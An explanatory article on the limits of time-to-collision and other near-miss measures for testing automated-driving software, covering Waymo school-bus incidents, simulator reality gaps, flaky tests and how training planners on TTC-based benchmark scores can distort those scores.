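US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove round it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car passing in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then along its other side. NHTSA had no record of a crash.

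Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

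In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

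TTC would probably have registered few of these events. A car that steers round a stationary bus in good time is not on a collision course with the bus or with children standing on the pavement. The danger is that a child may step out from in front of the bus. If the car is travelling at 8 m/s and a child appears 4 m ahead, TTC starts at 0.5 seconds, and the car needs more than 5 m to stop. If that happens in one pass in 1,000, the 25 documented passes very probably include no such case. A simulation would include one only if a child steps out in it.

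TTC can miss dangerous violations because a car can break the law without coming close to hitting anyone. Waymo says in the recall notice that its system for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout. That system would certainly prevent some collisions, but it cannot stop a car in less than its braking distance. The law keeps cars away from places where a child may appear within that distance, so a tester who waits for near misses is checking for the fault too late.

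Another case involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed. A simulation of the driving software alone would not include the assistant, so no measure applied to it could have revealed this failure.

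### Kerbs, floods and closed roads

Many TTC calculations leave out kerbs, barriers and debris, but a tester can add them if the simulator's map contains them. TTC then falls as a car drifts towards a barrier, and a small drift that the software corrects counts as a near miss. Like the undetected lorry, an undetected barrier straight ahead produces no near misses.

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned hazards that are harder to capture with time-to-collision (TTC). In one, NHTSA (2026) warned that the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In the other, NHTSA warned that the software might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. A car in a flood or an empty construction zone has no collision partner, so TTC is undefined unless the tester has anticipated the hazard and marked the water or closed lanes as an obstacle.

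### What other measures add, and their false alarms

TTC calculated in two or more dimensions registers some of the failures that one-dimensional TTC misses. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) bases the calculation on a model of how each vehicle steers and accelerates, and includes obstacles and the edge of the road as well as other vehicles. In the paper's simulations, one-dimensional TTC differed from the fuller version by about 20% for values below 1.5 seconds and by up to 300% for larger ones. A 20% error is enough to move many encounters across a 1.5-second threshold.

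Counting the road edge as an obstacle can cause many false alarms. Take a car driving at 15 m/s round a bend with a radius of 100 m, with 1.5 m between its side and the edge. If the calculation assumes a constant heading, the car will appear to be about 1.2 seconds from leaving the road throughout the bend. Assuming constant steering removes that alarm but creates another at the end of the bend, where the car is about to straighten. Using the software's planned path would avoid both, but an error in the plan could hide a real danger.

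Because PET needs no projection of future motion, it can register an undetected cyclist who crosses just ahead of the car. It is undefined when nobody crosses the car's path, so it misses most of the school-bus passes, phantom braking and fixed objects. It also works badly for cars in the same lane, where it amounts to the time gap between them. In dense traffic that gap is often close to 1 second, so a PET threshold would flag ordinary driving.

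DRAC is more useful for removing false alarms than for finding missed failures. A car moving at 1 m/s, 1 m behind a stopped car, has a TTC of 1 second but needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², so a DRAC threshold would correctly exclude it. But as Li and colleagues note, DRAC covers only conflicts along the direction of travel, and it depends on the same projected collision as TTC.

Rule checks can find failures that involve no close approach. A simulator tracks whether a bus has its stop arm out, so a simple check would flag every car that passes the bus while the arm is extended. Similar checks would flag cars that run red lights, enter closed lanes or brake hard with a clear road ahead. But someone has to write each rule, including its exceptions, and decide which takes priority when two conflict. The school-bus fault arose because Waymo's software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over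 staying stopped, and a checker with the same priorities would have missed it.

For junctions in towns, Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures instead of relying on TTC. This produces more false alarms. If four measures each independently flag 1% of safe runs, together they flag about 3.9%, or 39,000 in a million. That is too many recordings for people to watch, but a computer can rerun them with the other road users' reactions removed, or discard those in which the tested car detected the hazard and braked in good time. An emergency-braking system has to act before any such check is possible, so a tester working in simulation can use a more sensitive set of measures than a car on the road can.

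## Whether simulators produce the near misses that roads would

Collecting more near misses in simulation helps only if similar ones would happen on a road. A simulated encounter depends on the driving stack, but also on how other road users behave, what the sensors return and how the car responds to its brakes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. One that is more benign than reality gives developers false confidence because it misses failures that would happen on the road, while a harsher one raises false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

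### Conflict counts from simulated traffic

Road engineers faced this problem before developers of automated vehicles did. Crash records cannot help an authority choose between two designs for an unbuilt junction, so the US government commissioned software to count conflicts in simulated traffic. The Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) reads vehicle paths from a traffic microsimulation, finds the conflicts and sorts them into crossing, rear-end and lane-change types. An earlier report by the U.S. Department of Transportation had required that the software's measures first distinguish safer designs from more dangerous ones. Only then was it worth testing whether simulated conflicts matched those that observers count in the street.

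The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) compared simulated morning-peak conflicts at 83 junctions in British Columbia with crash records. The simulated conflicts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a conventional model based on traffic volume explained about 68%.

The simulated traffic also had the wrong mix of conflicts. At the junction of Gilley and Kingsway, the Federal Highway Administration lists an hourly average of 63.4 rear-end conflicts, 6.2 lane-change conflicts and no crossing conflicts over five simulated hours. Crossing conflicts were probably absent because a rule-based driver turns across traffic only when the gap meets a programmed minimum, and never misjudges the gap. They are the most important conflicts to reproduce, since in the SHRP2 data a turning near-crash corresponded to about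 seven times as many severe crashes as a rear-end one.

The engineers also modelled five other junctions, each in four simulators. These are the conflict totals for two of the five.

| Junction and peak hour | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, morning | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| 1, evening | 47 | 156 | 118 | 878 |
| 2, morning | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| 2, evening | 214 | 619 | 485 | 4,652 |

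For junction 1 in the morning peak, the highest conflict total from the four simulators is 26 times the lowest, so none of the totals can be read as a rate. The ranking of the junctions is more consistent, with all four simulators producing more conflicts at junction 2 than at junction 1 in both peaks. But from the morning to the evening peak, conflicts at junction 2 rise by 18% in VISSIM and double in TEXAS, while they fall by 14% in Paramics and 38% in AIMSUN. A large difference between two sites can therefore hold across simulators when a smaller one does not. Successive versions of driving software usually differ only a little, so which version appears safer may depend on the simulator.

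### How other road users set the margin

Suppose a tested car pulls out at 10 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and is slow to speed up. The lowest TTC then depends entirely on how the car behind responds.

| What the car behind does | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once, at 2 m/s² | 4.0 s |
| Brakes after 1.5 s, at 3 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| Speeds up at 2 m/s² for 1.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² | 1.3 s |
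| Follows a recorded path and never reacts | 0 (collision) |

The tested car drives identically in all four cases. With polite traffic, the tester sees nothing wrong and cannot tell this software version from one that waits for a 40 m gap. Aggressive traffic produces a near miss that few real drivers would have caused. The collision in the last row is an artefact of replay, because the recorded driver had no car in front to brake for.

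Some simulators let the tester set how strongly cars give way. The generator in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* produces an entering car and a circulating car that would reach the same point at nearly the same time, then scales how strongly the entering car gives way, from 0 to 1. The safety margin grows as the setting rises. This is useful for testing a system at a chosen level of difficulty, but it means the number of near misses depends partly on the setting the tester chooses.

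Learned agents are supposed to remove that choice by copying recorded drivers, and in the Leeds junction study they did produce far more usable near misses than rule-based traffic, but also far too many collisions. But a model can copy people badly. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model on 3,279 human lane changes in motorway traffic. Even after training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases when it faced the same conditions again, and it kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. Newer agents are probably better, but for anyone counting near misses the unrealistic margins are more worrying than the crashes, because a margin that is half a second too generous looks like good driving and is harder to notice.

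### The reference drivers in Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, governs the approval of systems that take over lane-keeping on motorways. It includes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help decide whether a human could have prevented a collision. An automated system should do at least as well as that driver.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on reconstructions of 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in sharply. They removed the human driver's braking so that the driver's car kept a constant speed, and let each model respond instead.

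The first model detects a cut-in once the other car has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It then waits a fixed 1.15 seconds and brakes hard only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat.

| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the human | 27 events | 10 events |
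| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three crashes, the other car moved across quickly. A human reacts faster when the other car moves across faster, but the fixed-delay model does not account for lateral speed. The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault of reacting too early, and in one event it braked for a car still two lanes away.

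The crash comparison is slightly biased against the models because Olleja and colleagues studied near-crashes, in which the human drivers had by definition avoided a collision. The difference in timing is harder to dismiss, and it is large enough to change a near-miss count. If a human brakes at a TTC of 1.8 seconds and the speeds have been steady, a model that brakes half a second later does so at 1.3 seconds, and one that brakes 0.7 seconds earlier does so at 2.5 seconds. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the same cut-in is a near miss with the first model but not with the second. The regulation uses these models as benchmarks, not as simulated traffic, but a tester who used them to drive the surrounding cars would introduce both errors into the simulation.

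The car that cuts in is also scripted in this experiment. It completes its recorded path whatever the Fuzzy Safety Model does, and there is no following traffic, so the model is not penalized for braking early without need. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) makes a related criticism of the regulation, that it reduces each type of scenario to a particular set of parameters without examining whether they are the right ones.

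When Olleja and colleagues simulated the 38 human near-crashes with no driver reaction, only 24 ended in a collision. More than a third would therefore have ended without contact even if the driver had done nothing.

### What realistic sensors add

An object-level simulator bypasses perception, so perception errors occur only if the tester injects them, as Warner and colleagues did with position noise for their lorry. The frequency of the resulting near misses then depends on the error rate the tester assumed. A tester who removes one pedestrian in 500 from the planner's view instead of one in 1,000 will get about twice as many near misses of that kind. This tests how well the planner handles a missed pedestrian but gives no evidence of how often the software misses one.

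With synthetic camera images or lidar returns, detection failures can arise without anyone scripting them. Learned world models extend this advantage to scenes that no car has recorded. But even if a synthetic image looks perfect to a person, the software may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the road, or succeed where it would have failed on the road. It might detect a simulated pedestrian early enough to stop with a wide margin, but detect the same pedestrian on the road too late to avoid hitting her.

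Whether a synthetic scene is good enough therefore depends on the software's errors, and studies rarely settle the question. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 76% tried to narrow it. Only 61 studies reported measurements in more than one of four categories (sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and doing so does not by itself show that a given discrepancy changes a test's result.

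Engineers in industry have similar doubts. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. They saw promise in 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from a cloud of small translucent blobs, but said that it still reproduces materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly. One added that, however good the images, a network may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on the car's own computer, where it may also respond more slowly.

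### Repeating a test

Many simulators do not always give the same result when a test is repeated, and a tester can check for this before comparing a simulator with the road. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes flakiness to image rendering, physics calculations and programs that run side by side in no fixed order. The driving software can also contribute. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found that many failures of Baidu's Apollo were not fully reproducible, largely because Apollo does not always respond identically to the same input.

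Estimates of how common flaky tests are in driving simulation vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

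The effect on a comparison of two versions is easy to work out for the worst case, in which each flaky scenario passes or fails with even odds. If F scenarios are flaky, the difference in failures between two identical versions has a standard deviation of

√(F/2).

With 1,000 scenarios of which 3% are flaky, F is 30 and chance alone will often produce a difference of up to about 8 failures. If a third are flaky, that difference rises to about 25. A developer whose update removed 15 failures could trust that result only in the first case. Running every scenario ten times and averaging would reduce the 25 to about 8, but would take ten times as much computation.

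### Changing the simulator

Repeating a test reduces the effect of random flakiness but not of errors built into the simulator, which show up only when someone runs the same test elsewhere. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Tests in both exposed weaknesses in the system, but identical scenarios led to different safety violations and different movements of cars and pedestrians. They recommended testing in more than one simulator.

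Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures recur in other simulators. They used the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey to search for roads on which three learned lane-keeping systems would drift more than 2.2 m from the lane centre. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if it recurred every time.

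On average, 47% of the failures found in one simulator recurred in both of the others. When the search ran each road in two simulators at once and favoured roads that caused trouble in both, 70% recurred in the third. Part of that increase is automatic, because these failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more. The rate also depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99% for one lane-keeping system and 25% for another, so no pair is reliably better for every system.

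In a preliminary check in the same study, all three systems stayed in lane on 16 ordinary roads in every simulator, ten times out of ten. The simulators' results matched for normal driving but differed for failures, so a developer cannot validate a simulator for rare events by showing that it reproduces ordinary ones.

These failures were lane departures on empty roads. Near misses with other vehicles may carry over less well, because only a narrow range of values counts as a near miss. A slight change in braking response can raise the lowest TTC from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, so that the event no longer counts, while a high-speed collision would still be a collision. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, note that research groups usually reconstruct the road themselves, and that two reconstructions of the same site can give different results.

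Agreement between simulators does not show that they match the road. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin better than either did alone, but the digital twin is a third virtual model.

### Putting a real car in the loop

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a real Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place, and connected it to Openpilot. Openpilot received camera images from CARLA, and the real car's wheels and steering determined where the virtual car went. In the main test, the car accelerated to 30 mph and had to stop for a stationary sedan or ambulance.

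Beck and colleagues tested Openpilot with a real car, and many of the runs ended in a collision or nearly did. When they repeated the tests entirely in software, the results showed little sign of danger. Both set-ups used the same source of images, so the difference came mainly from the simulated car, which responded to Openpilot's commands much more sharply than the real one. A developer who counted near misses only in software would not have found the problem.

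The simulated car only roughly matched the Toyota. It had the Toyota's weight and steering ratio but a Tesla's wheelbase, so a carefully calibrated model might have closed much of the gap. The study also doesn't show how Openpilot behaves on a road, because Openpilot's camera received only CARLA's images and the researchers had switched off the radar.

They then tested perception by itself. They moved the virtual car along a fixed path, fed the images to Openpilot's vision network and recorded how far it overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Across nine combinations of weather, light and vehicle, the average overestimate in these perception-only tests correlated at −0.90 with the real car's average minimum TTC. The perception error predicted which conditions would be dangerous, even though the all-software drives had not. This favours the view that developers should look for warning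 signs inside the stack, at least for errors that vary in size.

Stops were safest in sun glare, and Beck and colleagues could not explain why. In a further 333 fixed-path runs, the network did badly with the sun behind the car and to its right, apparently because roadside pillars cast shadows across the scene. That could be a real weakness of the network or a quirk of how CARLA draws shadows, and telling which would require testing the network on real images.

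*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated tests with real driving, though only with a scale-model car, which used a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks with obstacles. The study repeated the real tests in three other setups: pure simulation, the real car receiving simulated images, and mixed reality, where software draws virtual obstacles into the real camera feed. Mixed reality came closest to reproducing the real failures. Simulated images caused more of the divergence from the real tests than simulated vehicle dynamics did.

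That need not contradict the Openpilot result, because the two experiments measured different things. Beck's team used simulated images throughout, so they could detect only errors in the car's response. Braking also matters more for a full-sized car stopping from 30 mph than for a model car steering round a box. Both studies found that pure simulation can hide failures, and a developer has no reason to rule out either cause.

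### What each kind of simulator can support

The three uses of near misses require different kinds of accuracy from the simulator. To find a fault, a tester needs only one run that an engineer can later confirm, so false alarms waste time but do no lasting harm. Ranking two versions of a driving system requires the simulator's errors to affect both about equally. Estimating a failure rate requires the errors to be small or of known size.

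| Simulator | Finding faults | Ranking versions | Estimating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic microsimulation | no, since it usually contains no driving stack | road designs that differ clearly | only after calibration against local records |
| Object-level, replayed traffic | planning faults, once reactions that the replay left out have been ruled out as the cause | only while the car stays close to the recorded drive | no |
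| Object-level, reactive traffic | prediction and planning faults | planners, if several kinds of agent give the same order | at best the part due to planning |
| Sensor-level | perception faults too, subject to checks on real sensor data | whole stacks, if the update does not change how they handle synthetic images | not on present evidence |
| Real car with simulated sensors | faults in how the car responds | large differences, since runs are slow | no, for the same reason |

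A developer could try to correct a simulated near-miss rate with a factor measured on the road. Suppose the current version of the driving system has 30 near misses per 10,000 km in simulation and 10 on the road, so the simulator overstates the rate threefold. If the next version has 15 in simulation, the corrected forecast for the road is 5. But if the developer achieved that improvement by training the perception network on more synthetic images, the network may only have become better at interpreting simulated images, in which case the road rate would still be 10.

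## What happens when driving systems are trained on time-to-collision

Hydén's observers watched drivers who did not know the formula for a serious conflict and had no reason to game it. Developers, however, can train a learned planner to raise a score that includes TTC. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this happens to driving scores.

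### TTC in the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores

nuPlan is a benchmark in which planning software drives through simulated scenes based on recorded traffic. Its closed-loop score is a weighted average multiplied by penalties for serious failures, such as causing a collision or leaving the road. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) gives the weights as 5 for TTC, 5 for progress along the route and 4 for obeying the speed limit, and comfort counts for less. The TTC term is pass or fail. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), a run gets 1 if TTC stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, describes the scoring as an initial proposal, tuned by hand.

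*NAVSIM* (2024) adapted this score for software that works from camera images and lidar. The software sees a recorded scene once and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives the car along that path while the recorded traffic replays around it without reacting. For each scene,

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. P measures progress, C measures comfort and T is the pass-or-fail time-to-collision term, which makes up 5/12, or 42%, of the weighted average.

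The formula implicitly weights near misses against collisions. In an otherwise perfect scene, a near miss lowers the score from 1 to 7/12, a loss of 0.42, while a collision with a road user lowers it to 0. A planner that avoids three near misses but causes one extra collision therefore gains 0.25 overall. The SHRP2 recordings contained at least 16 near-crashes for each severe crash, so by that ratio three near misses correspond to less than a fifth of a severe crash.

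The four-second limit can also let through paths that end too close to an obstacle for the car to stop in time. Suppose a path ends with the car 20 m behind a stopped lorry and still travelling at 20 m/s. TTC is 1 second, so the path passes if the threshold is nuPlan's 0.95 seconds, but the car needs 33 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

### TTC as a reward

Developers usually train an end-to-end planner to imitate human driving, then refine it, often with reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use the NAVSIM score, which includes TTC, as the reward. *CARE-Drive* (2026), for example, uses this score to both train and test a planner. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a related score that also includes TTC to train a network that then chooses among candidate paths. TTC can also enter supervised training,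 since Ferrag and colleagues offer their outcome labels for that purpose.

Most of the reinforcement learning that Yang and Wang's survey covers compares several paths for the same scene. The software proposes a group of paths, the scorer rates each one, and training makes the paths that beat the group's average more likely:

advantage of a path = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

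Suppose a planner proposes four paths towards a pedestrian. Two brake early and score 1.0, and two brake late and score 0.58 because their time-to-collision fell too low. The average is 0.79, so training favours early braking. Now suppose the software has not detected a parked lorry, and all four paths run into it. They all score 0, so the planner learns nothing from the collision penalty, however severe it is, unless at least one path avoids the lorry.

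Training can also concentrate on near misses without rewarding a high TTC. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, alternately trained a car and the vehicles around it on a simulated motorway. They rewarded the other vehicles for approaching and blocking the car but penalised forceful impacts, so that the car would practise on dangerous situations it had some chance of escaping. The car's own reward penalised collisions but did not include distance or TTC, so the car had no incentive to keep TTC just above a limit.

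### How the count can mislead after training

A planner might sometimes brake late, which TTC registers, and very occasionally fail to detect a parked lorry and hit it without any near misses beforehand. The table gives invented figures for a million simulated runs of such a planner, before and after training that removes 95% of the late braking.

| Fault | Near misses before | Collisions before | Near misses after | Collisions after |
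|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 1,900 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Undetected lorry | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,900 | 110 | 95 | 15 |

After training, the planner has 86% fewer collisions and 95% fewer near misses, so the number of near misses per collision has fallen from about 17 to about six. A developer who still applied the old ratio would expect five or six collisions when there are actually 15. Undetected lorries caused 9% of collisions before training and now cause two-thirds, so most of the remaining collisions come without a warning.

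The second fault is hard to remove through training because it is rare. NAVSIM's training set has about 103,000 scenes, so a failure that occurs ten times in a million scenes would appear in it about once.

Training on a pass-or-fail threshold can also lower the near-miss count without making the car much safer. If a planner learns to raise the minimum TTC of some encounters from 0.9 to 1.0 seconds, a count with a 0.95-second threshold no longer includes them. This would probably also distort estimates from extreme value theory, because minimum TTCs would cluster just above the threshold instead of becoming steadily rarer towards contact.

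### Whether high scores mean good driving

*NAVSIM* found that, across 151 planners, its score agreed with nuPlan's closed-loop score much better than did older measures based on distance from the human driver's path. It also notes that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, because its traffic does not react and a planner's errors cannot build up.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight planners' published NAVSIM results with their driving scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. The whole NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, 0.59 for time-to-collision (TTC) alone and 0.45 for the collision term. When they dropped TTC and comfort from the NAVSIM formula, the correlation stayed at 0.90.

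This is weak evidence against TTC. All eight planners passed the TTC test in 93% to 97% of scenes, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best TTC result but came fifth in closed loop, and without it the correlation for TTC rises to about 0.79. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's closed-loop rank to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that their version of the benchmark reports slow driving separately, so this explanation doesn't fit well. The driving score also combines route completion with several kinds of infraction, so none of these figures is a correlation with collisions.

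Planners with respectable scores can still fail badly in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Among end-to-end planners, UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%, although UniAD had passed NAVSIM's time-to-collision (TTC) test in 92.9% of scenes. Because UniAD learned by imitation, its failures show that a good TTC result guarantees little, but they don't show the effect of training on TTC.

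### Planners before and after training

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing that. They compared published planners before and after training on the NAVSIM score or a closely related one.

The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. When Zhu and colleagues shifted 42 paths sideways so that the car drove an average of 8.8 m against the direction of traffic, the TTC results were identical and the average score changed by 0.00002. Training made faults that the score leaves out somewhat more common in some planners. For ReCogDrive-2B, the score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. Another planner, NoRD, improved on all three measures, so training does not always make such faults more common.

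For Plan-R1, a planner tested in nuPlan, TTC made up half of the weighted part of the reward. Training raised the planner's closed-loop score in replayed traffic from 0.855 to 0.889, mostly because it stayed on the road and made progress more reliably. The TTC term moved only from 0.901 to 0.902 and the collision term from 0.956 to 0.953, and both changes are within the range of chance. This result fits Yang and Wang's warning, in their survey, that a composite score can rise by exploiting an easy component. Because training barely changed the TTC term, TTC could hardly have lost its meaning as a safety measure here.

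The most striking result came from changing how the simulated car follows its plan. Zhu and colleagues ran each planner in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, first with a controller like NAVSIM's and then with playback, which moves the car exactly where the plan puts it. The table gives the average collision and TTC terms before and after optimisation (1 is perfect). Unlike the others, TOAD searches for a better-scoring path while driving, without further training.

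| Planner | Collision term, controller | TTC term, controller | Collision term, playback | TTC term, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.85 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.74 |
| NoRD | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
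| TOAD | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

Every planner's overall score improved with the controller, but three of the five got much worse with playback. In one scene, the trained Qwen-Drive repeatedly planned to slow down, then replaced that plan with a faster one. It sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. Playback is the less realistic condition, since real cars have controllers, but the result shows that a gain in score can depend on a detail of the simulator.

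TTC still indicated danger in these tests. Where collisions became much more common, the TTC term fell by a similar amount. Some of that agreement is automatic, because TTC usually falls below the threshold before a collision. ReCogDrive-8B may be an exception. After training, its collision term under playback was slightly lower than its TTC term, so some of its collisions occurred in scenes that passed the TTC test, unless rounding explains the difference.

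No published study seems to measure how the ratio of near misses to crashes changes when developers train a planner on TTC. TOAD's figures are slight evidence of the expected pattern. Under playback, the share of scenes that failed the TTC test fell from about 6% to 4%, while the number of scenes with collisions fell only from five to four in an earlier run of the test. Five collisions are far too few to establish a change in the ratio.

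### Fewer near misses and fewer crashes

One argument for this training is that the near misses it removes are real dangers. A planner that brakes earlier for pedestrians will hit fewer of them, however the training affects near-miss statistics. Recent results support this. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved both a planner's collision rate and its time-to-collision. In *SAFER* (2026), adding a risk penalty raised the driving score by 0.08, entirely through fewer infractions.

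The reply is a convincing argument for training on TTC, and the invented example supports it, since collisions fell from 110 to 15. But the reply does not justify using the same near-miss count after training to estimate how many collisions remain.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is a weaker indicator when a planner reduces near misses by driving worse in other ways. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a planner that avoided collisions well after training on safety terms alone but made little progress. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further training raised the share of one planner's paths without a collision from 56% to 74% on recordings from a real vehicle, but also increased unnecessary braking, which TTC largely misses. A general improvement can also leave one type of crash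 as frequent as before. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted Openpilot to drive in reconstructed scenes, reports better lane changes after closed-loop training but no fall in at-fault front collisions, which stayed at 15 scenes per training run.

### Keeping some measures out of training

One remedy is to train on some measures and test on others. If near misses measured by TTC fall by 95% and those counted by a measure not used in training fall by about as much, the improvement is probably general. If the second count hardly changes, the planner has mainly learned to score well on TTC.

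Developers need to hold back a measure that doesn't automatically improve with the one they train on. DRAC is a poor choice, because raising TTC at a given closing speed lowers DRAC. Missed detections, wrong-way driving and passing a stopped school bus are better choices, since a planner can improve its TTC without improving on any of them.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a mild version of this idea to a score based on human ratings of driving. The standard score checks the planned path only at three and five seconds, so a planner could score well with a strange path in between. The researchers trained on a modified score that checks every second and kept the standard one for the final test. Both scores use the same human ratings, so the test is only partly independent. *RefineDrive* (2026) instead changes the reward to give more credit for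 larger safety margins, so a planner gains by going well beyond a threshold. This reduces bunching just above the threshold but does not address failures that the margin doesn't measure.

Holding back a measure works only while developers don't use it to choose between versions. If they train 20 versions and release the one that scores best on the held-back measure, that measure has also become a target, though a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the whole scoring process again after optimisation, including with a different way of executing the plan. Developers using near misses would therefore need to estimate the ratio of near misses to collisions again for each trained version, using importance sampling or multilevel splitting to produce enough collisions for the estimate.

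## What records from the road show

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate the ratio between near misses and collisions in simulation. A developer would need data on real crashes to check whether that ratio holds on real roads. Hydén's group compared conflicts at 115 junctions with years of police crash records. No published study appears to have done the same for an automated fleet, though a company may have done so privately. Several recent studies each cover part of the comparison.

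### Hard braking and crashes on the same roads

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, made the same kind of comparison as Hydén on a much larger scale, using hard braking instead of conflicts. The team, most of whom work at Google, used data from cars running Android Auto, which connects a phone to the car's display. They counted every time a car slowed more sharply than a set threshold in September 2025. They compared these counts with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes from ten years, on some 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. About 18 times as many stretches had hard braking that month as had a reported crash in a typical month.

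They fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. In outline,

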